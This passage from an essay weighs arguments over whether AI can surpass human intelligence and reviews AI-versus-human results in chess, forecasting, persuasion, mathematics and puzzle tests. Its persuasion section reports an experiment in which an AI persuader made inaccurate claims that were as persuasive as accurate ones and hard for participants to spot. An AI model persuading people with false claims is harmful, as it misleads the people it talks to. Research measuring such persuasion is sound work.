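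Evolution produced brains without a predictive model of them, so it is also a counterexample to the idea that making a mind requires such a model. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that engineers can't wait for evolution, but then the obstacle is time rather than mathematics. ChatGPT has also weakened their claim about conversation. Rapaport noted in 2023 that it arguably did produce appropriate replies in any given conversation, although he denied that it understood them.

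### Is it too hard to learn intelligence from data?

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and that a machine could therefore do it in principle. But they deny that anyone can find the right program in a realistic amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024), they offer a proof that this search is intractable.

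They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, small enough for her computer's memory, whose success rate $p$ meets the condition

$$p \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n)$$

The success rate is the probability that the program reacts to a randomly chosen situation as a human might. Each situation takes at most $n$ bits to describe, and $h$ of the $b$ possible behaviours are ones a human might show in it. If 4 out of 100 behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 4% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $1/n^2$. Her attempts to produce such a program don't all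 have to succeed.

The proof depends on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples of inputs, each with the label 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given the standard assumption that a large family of hard problems has no efficient solution. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

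1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle as though they were human behaviour, and let it produce a program.
3. Test the program on new examples. Repeat several times and keep the best result.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance".
5. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, which is impossible. So Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

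Intractability is a serious obstacle because the computation required soon exceeds what any possible computer could do, as it does when checking every combination of $n$ yes-or-no decisions as $n$ grows. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI of the near future will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is far more structured. For instance, the chess moves people make obey the rules of chess. A method that exploits such structure could, without contradiction, learn human behaviour and fail completely at the puzzle.

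Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The same proof would imply that no program can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, although programs have done that well since 2012. It would even imply that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mathematics does establish that no efficient method can learn *every* pattern that looks learnable, and computer scientists have known results like this since the 1980s.

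One possible repair to the argument is that people with pen and paper can carry out nearly any procedure, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can work back from the result. Part of human behaviour may therefore be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that learning becomes easier if the data include the person's written steps. If the data leave out a secret key the person used, the output is unpredictable, but he doesn't consider that an interesting failure. He adds that learning methods have inductive biases, tendencies to try some patterns before others, and that a suitable bias can make a hopeless search easy. Children presumably learn human behaviour this way, using evolved biases. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable either, and that good biases for human-level AI might never be found.

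The theorem also concerns a different task from exceeding the brain, because Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people. A machine could be very bad at predicting which chess move a person would make and still beat that person every time. So even a repaired proof wouldn't show that learning can't produce a better thinker, unless a machine must behave like a human before it can think better than one.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

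Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. No scientist can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly expects machines to think in many new ways, some useful for problems we can't solve alone, but he would call such machines alien rather than superhuman.

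Kelly also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He predicts that machines will likewise exceed us in many dimensions of thinking, but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

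The psychologist Steven Pinker came to a similar view in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker has defended IQ tests, and one of Aaronson's friends asked why a quantity that varies among humans couldn't continue beyond them. Pinker answered that general intelligence, as psychologists measure it, is a statistical summary of how people differ, like the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may tend to be good fencers, but the score doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody can design a superathlete by extrapolating it. He added that programs from the 1970s could outdo people on parts of an IQ test, such as remembering strings of digits, but were no use for curing cancer.

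Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can list flight, X-ray vision and super-strength, and would recognise them on sight. But people imagined these powers, and no single physiology produces all of them. Real machines use quite different methods to fly and to detect X-rays.

Aaronson replied that this changes the subject. If people would recognise a superintelligence when they saw one, the idea is coherent, and the remaining question is whether one can exist. As a rough test, he suggested a mind whose understanding exceeds John von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device that plays music, sends messages, keeps a calendar and does difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why one "superpower" should do all those things. That would have been a useful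 reminder to engineers of the time that each was very hard, but a bad argument that general-purpose computers were incoherent.

Pinker is right that a list of abilities doesn't explain how to build anything. But a machine could have every ability on the list by combining many different mechanisms, as a phone does to perform its functions, and the number of mechanisms wouldn't matter to its owner.

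The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give the most careful version of the many-dimensions argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and point out that there are countless goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. Any formula that produced a single score would have an equally plausible rival that produced a very different one. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it has superhuman abilities but also fails in ways that few people would.

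An example shows how much of this argument one can accept. Suppose only mathematics and persuasion matter, and each is scored from 0 to 10.

| | Mathematics | Persuasion | Average, equal weights | Average, persuasion counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Machine A | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Machine B | 10 | 6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

Whether machine A is more intelligent than the person depends on the weights, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about A. Machine B is better at both, so it comes out ahead on any weights at all. In general, if a machine has scores $m_1, \dots, m_k$ and a person has $h_1, \dots, h_k$, and every $m_i$ is greater than the matching $h_i$, then

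$$\sum_i w_i m_i > \sum_i w_i h_i$$

for every choice of positive weights $w_i$. The comparison doesn't even need numbers, only an order within each ability. So "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning without a single scale of intelligence.

The many-dimensions argument is better evidence that a machine like B would be rare than that it would be impossible. If two minds each had 20 unrelated abilities and chance decided which was better at each, one particular mind would be ahead on all 20 about once in a million times. But a machine's abilities are related, because more memory or computing power helps with many of them at once. Engineers also find a machine's weaknesses and work on them.

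Kelly's trade-offs hold only when resources are fixed. Suppose a brain divides 20 watts equally among four abilities, 5 watts each. A machine with 20 kilowatts can give each ability 5,000 watts, and it would still be ahead on all four if it used every watt 100 times less effectively. It can also switch between specialist programs, such as one for chess and one for translation, as the task requires. Physical machines can't do this easily, because a vehicle with a crane, wings and a propeller has to carry the weight of all three. Programs don't have this problem, although choosing the right specialist and combining the results of several may be difficult.

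Which abilities matter depends on the goal. Some goals require being human, such as winning an ordinary marathon or keeping a friend company when they want a person there. A machine can't do those better, but that isn't because the brain thinks better. For the arguments about catastrophe that Carlsmith examines, the abilities that matter are those that confer power. A machine could be superhuman at all of them even if it still misinterpreted cartoons.

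Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that as long as machines work so differently from brains, people will probably stay better at some things. They consider a mix of strengths and weaknesses much likelier than superiority in virtually all tasks, though they don't say that a machine like B is impossible. This is a reasonable guess about the near future, but a difference in design is only a reason to expect different strengths. If all the machine's abilities keep growing, it may eventually surpass people even at the tasks it does worst. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn sceptics against drawing large conclusions from odd mistakes. Image classifiers can fail on pictures altered in ways that people don't notice, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that to show that people lack general intelligence.

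Kelly also argues that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence should be finite too, and he asks why humans can't be at the maximum. A limit on intelligence seems plausible, but it gives no reason to think humans are near it, just as the limit on speed doesn't mean that sprinters run at close to the speed of light.

### Would the same arguments rule out large machines?

The satire that Tegmark and eight co-authors published on 1 April 2017, a few weeks before Kelly's essay, gives seven "proofs" that no machine could be larger than a human. It names no targets. A parody like this can be a serious test of an argument about intelligence. If the same argument, applied to size, would prove something false, then either the reasoning is bad or it relies on a premise that is true of intelligence but false of size.

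One of the seven parody arguments is that biologists can't explain how a single cell grows into an adult, because the body is too complex, so nobody can build a machine larger than an adult. This resembles Landgrebe and Smith's argument, and it fails because a shipbuilder can build something larger than an adult without understanding human growth. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the only way to build an intelligent machine is to copy the human system. This is their first premise, and the parody shows how much their argument depends on it.

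Another "proof" holds that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, since one could measure height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. The satire concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed people in one dimension, but denies that this is real largeness. The parody works well against Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A cargo ship is larger than a person by every sensible measure, so the comparison is meaningful even though nobody has agreed on one measure. The parody works less well against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because measures of size tend to rise together. A longer ship is nearly always heavier, but a machine that improves at chess is less certain to improve at persuasion.

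A third argument is that a machine and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone. People make a similar claim about intelligence, that teams of humans and machines will always do better than machines alone. This claim is weaker than the one about size, because adding a human always adds size but doesn't always improve decisions. A strong chess program, for example, may play worse if a weak player can overrule it.

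The last "proof" in the satirical paper "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" combines quantum mechanics, Gödel's theorem and some irrelevant equations, then concludes that supersized machines cannot be made. It parodies Penrose's subject matter well but does not test his argument, which has real steps. Answering Lucas and Penrose requires finding the step that fails. The satire also has no counterpart to the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, though Guerzhoy's use of ImageNet is the same technique as the satire's.

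The biggest difference is that people had seen things larger than a human, such as whales and mountains, long before anyone built a ship. Nobody has seen a mind that is better than people at everything. The parody can therefore expose bad arguments that such a mind is impossible, but it provides no evidence that one could exist.

### What experts expect

The satirical paper "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" says that many academics who worry about supersized machines accept that the machines are unlikely to arrive soon. Surveys of real AI experts are also mostly about when advanced AI will arrive. None of the main surveys includes a question about whether a mind better than the human brain is physically possible.

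The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run by the research group AI Impacts, comes closest to asking researchers whether machines could exceed the brain. Its 738 respondents were told to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were then asked how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow. The median answer was 10% within two years of that point and 60% within thirty, up from 50% within thirty in 2016. However, the question defined "vastly better" as vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. A researcher who thought machines would soon be vastly cheaper than people, but could never have better ideas, could therefore have answered 100%.

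The next survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend a lot on the wording.

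Even so, a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 is hard to reconcile with a majority who think that machines can never outperform people. But the question about tasks only requires machines to be slightly better than human workers, so someone who holds the near-limit claim could give the same forecast. The other 50% doesn't measure belief in impossibility, because it includes the chance that progress is slow and the machines arrive after 2047.

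## Tests in which machines are compared with the best humans

If a machine beats the best humans at a task, this proves only that human performance was not the maximum on that task. The machine may be poor at everything else, and it may have won through speed rather than better ideas. A loss proves even less, since a newer machine may win a year later. A tie is the hardest result to interpret, because the machine may have reached a limit that nobody can pass, or the test may have taken place just as machines were overtaking people.

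These tests matter most for the near-limit claim, because it has testable consequences. If people already do a task almost as well as possible, no machine should ever beat them at it by much.

### Chess

Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player with rating $R_A$ who meets one with rating $R_B$ can expect to score

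$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human player, has had a rating of around 2,840 in recent years. The chess program Stockfish is rated roughly 3,600 on lists based on games between programs. With a gap of about 750 points, Carlsen's expected score under the Elo formula is $1/(1 + 10^{750/400})$, which is about 1/76, or 0.013 per game. That is equivalent to two or three draws in 100 games.

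But the two ratings come from different lists, one based on games between people and the other on games between programs. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change the predictions for games between programs, but it would lower Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish to 0.004. Subtracting 200 points would raise it to 0.04. So nobody can say exactly how far ahead Stockfish is, but it would win a match easily on any of these figures.

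Humans clearly did not play chess close to the best possible level, but chess suits machines unusually well. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares the game program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved by practising and learning from the results. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because it could play against itself and losing a game did no harm, while the cars needed more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

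### A near-limit claim that can be tested

Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception. They think human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform people in only a few real-world mental tasks. Many other tasks, they say, have a high "irreducible error" caused by randomness in the world, and people already perform close to that limit.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans" with simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". Both predictions are narrower than many summaries of them. An AI that forecast better than an amateur or changed someone's mind about a tax would not refute them.

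A little algebra shows what irreducible error means. Suppose an event has a true chance $p$ of happening and a forecaster says $q$. One common way to score her is to count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and square the difference from her forecast. Her average error is then

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster always says 60% for events with a true chance of 70%. Her average squared error is 0.22, of which 0.21 comes from the randomness of the events and 0.01 from her own mistake. A perfect forecaster would still have an error of 0.21, so she could improve by only about 5%.

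However, the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose that with enough research she could divide those events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with 45%. A perfect forecaster's average error would then be about 0.15, 30% below the apparent minimum. A machine that can read far more than a person may therefore be able to reduce errors that no person could reduce with an afternoon of research.

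Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks there may be little room left to improve forecasts. In the study, markets in which people bet on outcomes beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that these percentages look small mainly because of how the study measured error. For the sports results, the gain from using a market was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' records. Leagues also keep teams evenly matched to hold viewers' interest, so sport is a poor guide to how predictable wars or elections are. The blog's author gives AI about a 70% chance of going far beyond the best human forecasters and a 30% chance of levelling off at or slightly above them.

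### Has AI beaten human forecasters?

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had answered questions such as what the price of Brent crude oil would be and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Entrants whose predictions stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also took second and fifth place, and people took third and fourth. The winning program's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

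This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and the questions extend only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such successes as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests.

A second comparison uses superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, so if any forecasters are near the limit, it is only the superforecasters.

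The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The top system, made by Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap at least this large would occur by chance 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists. Also, the institute collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has to adjust them statistically to compare them with forecasts on newer questions.

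Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions. It said that discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work, and that teams do better than individuals. This objection is directly relevant to the prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, who specifically mentioned teams.

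Good Judgment also worries about copying, because on some questions the AI systems saw the current prediction-market price, which is already a good forecast. The predictions of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with a forecaster who merely repeats the price. Of the entrants with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price. None reliably did better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests (at the usual 5% standard, 527 tests would produce about 26 winners by chance). The superforecasters' median forecast didn't reliably beat the price either, so there is no human lead on these questions for copying to explain.

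Some researchers have instead tested AI on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against relying on these tests, because information about the outcome often leaks into what the AI reads.

The best evidence is probably a live contest that Metaculus runs between AI programs and ten of its Pro Forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led the best team of programs by about 20 points per question, a difference far too large to be luck. By spring 2026, their lead had fallen to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for the summer, with a p-value of 0.935, which makes it a tie. The Pros still did better as individuals, and four of them beat every program.

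So the prediction about forecasting still holds, but only barely. The results cover many kinds of questions, not only geopolitical ones, and no AI has yet shown a clear advantage over a trained human team. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the programs should level off near their current performance, whereas if the programs are on their way past the human level, they should take a clear lead in the next year or two.

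People may keep an advantage longer on some kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. About a year before the post, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts the blogger consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

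The programs' main strength seems to be how much research they can do. Telling the Future says that an AI can do in half an hour what would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. With this kind of research, a program can sometimes split the 70% events in the earlier example into their two groups when a person doesn't have time to. This makes the programs faster than people, but it doesn't necessarily mean their judgement is better.

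### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. Participants were randomly assigned a human or an AI persuader and weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

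The human persuaders included the winners of a separate persuasion tournament and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The top persuader in most groups won £1,000.

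| Persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The coached debaters' figure compares them with the AI in the same experiment, while the others come from an analysis that combines three experiments.)

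In the first two experiments, no individual clearly beat the AI. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, and 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test whether this explained the AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages of human length at human speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation also fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups this number predicted persuasiveness very well. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making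 things up.

This supports both sides of the argument about human limits. Given the same time and number of words, trained people did as well as the AI, so there is no sign here that it has better ideas about how to persuade. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, and in this one it accounted for the AI's whole lead. The experiment may also have exaggerated that lead a little, because the people couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

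In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a professional from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the professionals increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, most of the effects had worn off. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

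None of this directly tests the prediction about persuasion. Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, and people give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection in 2025 to an earlier test, in which an AI tried to get people to give away a £20 bonus, so they can repeat it here without changing their standard. *AI is Not Normal Technology* was too quick to conclude that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion were already false or soon would be.

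However, the results undermine the reason behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to gain little because they thought human persuaders were near the limit, but in text conversations about policy and charity, humans were not near it. Self-interest could plausibly set a separate limit, if no choice of words would get most people to hand over their savings. But human fraudsters persuade some people to do so, and nobody knows how many more a better persuader could reach. A proper test would have to make participants lose something that matters to them, and few ethics committees would allow that.

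### Mathematics

The fastest change has been in mathematics. In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and the best AI solved about 5% of them. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. Its corrections addressed errors in 42% of the problems across FrontierMath as a whole, but corrections on that scale could not account for the rise.

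Mathematicians wrote these problems and knew the answers, so a perfect score shows that a machine can solve problems that some specialist could already solve, although probably no single person could solve them all. Testing whether machines can go further requires problems that nobody has solved.

Epoch has a set of 68 open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI solved 2 of them (about 3%) in a run with a fixed budget. In October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger batch of results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that it contained solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems (18%), with an average of about three hours of computing per question. The two success rates come from different problems and budgets, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

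Genewein and colleagues mention several other AI results from 2026, including a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. An AI wrote that proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Some other results still need checking. Genewein and colleagues list "candidate refutations" of a well-known hypothesis about hard problems, and OpenAI warned that the results in its October batch without a Lean proof could contain errors.

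If even a few of the important results are correct, mathematicians had not reached the maximum possible performance in those areas. It is harder to say how far below it they were, because some open problems have resisted decades of effort by famous people, while others are open because hardly anyone has tried them. A fair comparison would give good mathematicians the same problems and a fixed amount of time, and neither the Erdős run nor the October release did that.

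### Puzzles that people can already solve

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures the opposite gap, where people do well and machines do badly. The solver enters small, video-game-like worlds without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of the worlds.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and what happens to its earlier notes. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long task.

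The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. But the higher score should count when judging what a machine can do, because the harness is part of the machine, just as memory is part of a person. That score shows that people have lost nearly all of their lead on this test. It can't show that a machine has passed them, because people already solve every world.

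### Research without an answer key

Most research, unlike games, proofs and puzzles, has no definite result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks) the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the agents' results and rejected both. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

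This result is useful because the judges understood the questions thoroughly, and a good score on an automatic test could not have impressed them. It suggests that an agent can carry out the steps of a research project and still fail to produce research that an expert accepts. It also fits the complaint in *AI as Normal Technology* that the easier a task is to score, the less it usually resembles professional work. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, though this is very weak evidence that it could practise law.

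Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach to a question they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues describe their work as early evidence. Good researchers reject a lot of one another's work, so a larger study could measure how often they reject work by competent human teams that started from the same question. Companies have also released stronger models since July, and on ARC-AGI-3 models went from failing to a near-perfect score within a few months.

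### How far the results extend

AI's record against humans is uneven. Machines are far ahead at chess, and ahead at persuasion by text when they can write at full speed. They are roughly level with the best human teams at short-term forecasting. They have solved some mathematical problems that people had not, but in the two cases that Kirgis and colleagues studied, they did not produce research that satisfied experts.

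Much of this unevenness probably arises because some answers are easier to check than others. A program can play millions of practice games, and a model can learn from millions of mathematical problems with known solutions, but nobody can mark a million research projects. If that is the explanation, the unevenness reflects how people currently train machines and doesn't show that brains have an ability machines must lack. But it also means that published tests make AI look more capable than it is, because tasks that are easy to test are also easy to train on.

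The wins therefore don't show that machines are generally superior to humans, and someone who holds the many-dimensions view can accept every result above. The failures don't establish the near-limit claim either. That would require people to keep their lead, or machines to stop improving just above the human level, across a wide range of tasks and for a long time. Forecasting is the only area here where this might be about to happen.

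Since the first chess victories, machines have become able to beat people without a separate specialist program for each task. Stockfish can play only chess, but Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which can also write programs and solve mathematical problems. According to Hindustan Times, the forecasting programs are built around the same kind of model. GPT-6 Astra has the top scores on both FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3.

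Narayanan and Kapoor would compare AI with people who use AI, and they say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people. The best human forecasters already use AI. AI can hardly ever win this comparison, because a person can always copy its answer. The comparison makes sense if the question is whether people should stay in charge of decisions. But it can't show how good the human brain is, since a person who copies Stockfish's moves will play as well as Stockfish without being any better at chess.

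## Whether there are ideas no human could understand

Someone who copies the moves of the chess program Stockfish doesn't need to know why they are good, though with enough study he might work it out. A harder case would be a machine whose choices depend on a concept he couldn't learn however long he studied. Whether such concepts exist depends on human minds as much as on machines, and philosophers were arguing about it centuries before computers were built.

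### What it means for a mind to be closed

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the usual definition of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot "extend to a grasp" of it. A monkey, for example, presumably can't form the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist.

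Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set out three conditions for an idea to be beyond human understanding. First, the obstacle must lie in the human mind. The edge of the visible universe doesn't qualify, because a cleverer species couldn't observe anything beyond it either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, so a shortage of time, money or interest doesn't count. Third, it must be complete, so that people could never arrive at the true theory.

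McGinn describes a mind that is closed but still curious. Suppose a creature's ideas were all copies of things it had seen, heard or felt. It could notice that wood burns and wonder why, but it could never think of atoms, because it couldn't perceive them. Burning would puzzle it forever, even though burning isn't mysterious in itself.

McGinn thinks people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and studying the brain shows them only cells and signals. He also argues that a full theory of how brains produce experience would explain what it feels like for a bat to find its way by echoes. People can't form the concept of a feeling they never have, so they could not understand the full theory. This argument may prove less than McGinn wants, because people might still learn how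 human brains produce human experience and miss only the part of the theory about bats.

The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a similar distinction between problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. Children learn a language quickly from little evidence because they are born expecting languages of a certain kind, and the same expectations would make a very different kind of language hard or impossible to learn. Chomsky expects the abilities people use in science to have limits for the same reason. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) called this idea epistemic boundedness and defined it as "endogenously determined constraints on the kinds of problems that human beings can solve", meaning constraints that come from inside the mind.

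One reply to Fodor is that people don't have to build every concept themselves. A patient can worry about a protein in her blood even if she can't say what a protein is, because she relies on doctors who can. But this reply works only if some human expert has the concept. If only a machine had it, people could use the machine's word for it, but no human would understand what the word meant.

### Chimpanzees and nine-year-olds

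The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Tegmark's squirrel, which mistakes a plane for a weird bird, illustrates the same idea. The analogy assumes that the step from chimpanzees to humans belongs to a series that can continue. That is plausible, but some series end. People who count with a fixed list of number words eventually run out, however long the list is. With ten digits and the rule that a digit's position determines its value, they can write any whole number, so no other civilisation could have one that they couldn't write. If explaining things is like this, humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't, and there is no further threshold to cross.

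Thomas Nagel's example in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is harder to dismiss because it concerns people who can already explain things. Nagel imagines people whose minds stay at the age of nine for life. They can talk, ask why and give reasons, but they will never understand general relativity. If the world contained only such people, relativity could still be true, and a philosopher among them who claimed that they could conceive of everything real would be wrong. Nagel thinks we are probably in a similar position. In a later book, *Mind and Cosmos*, he wrote that it is "perfectly possible that the truth is beyond our reach" because of our "intrinsic cognitive limitations" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012).

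The example shows that closure is a coherent idea, but Nagel simply stipulates that these people can't learn relativity. Real nine-year-olds can't follow relativity partly because they haven't learned algebra, which schooling fixes. They may also lose track of long arguments, which written notes help with. Closure would require a third obstacle, a concept they couldn't form with any amount of teaching and paper, and Nagel doesn't show that they would face one.

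### Deutsch's argument that nothing explicable is beyond us

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a founder of quantum computing, thinks there is no third obstacle. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as universal explainers, beings that can understand anything that can be explained. He summarised his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch* (2022). Together with the book, it gives an argument like this:

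1. The brain is a universal computer. With enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other physical system can run.
2. So, as far as hardware goes, a more capable mind can differ from a human one only in speed and memory.
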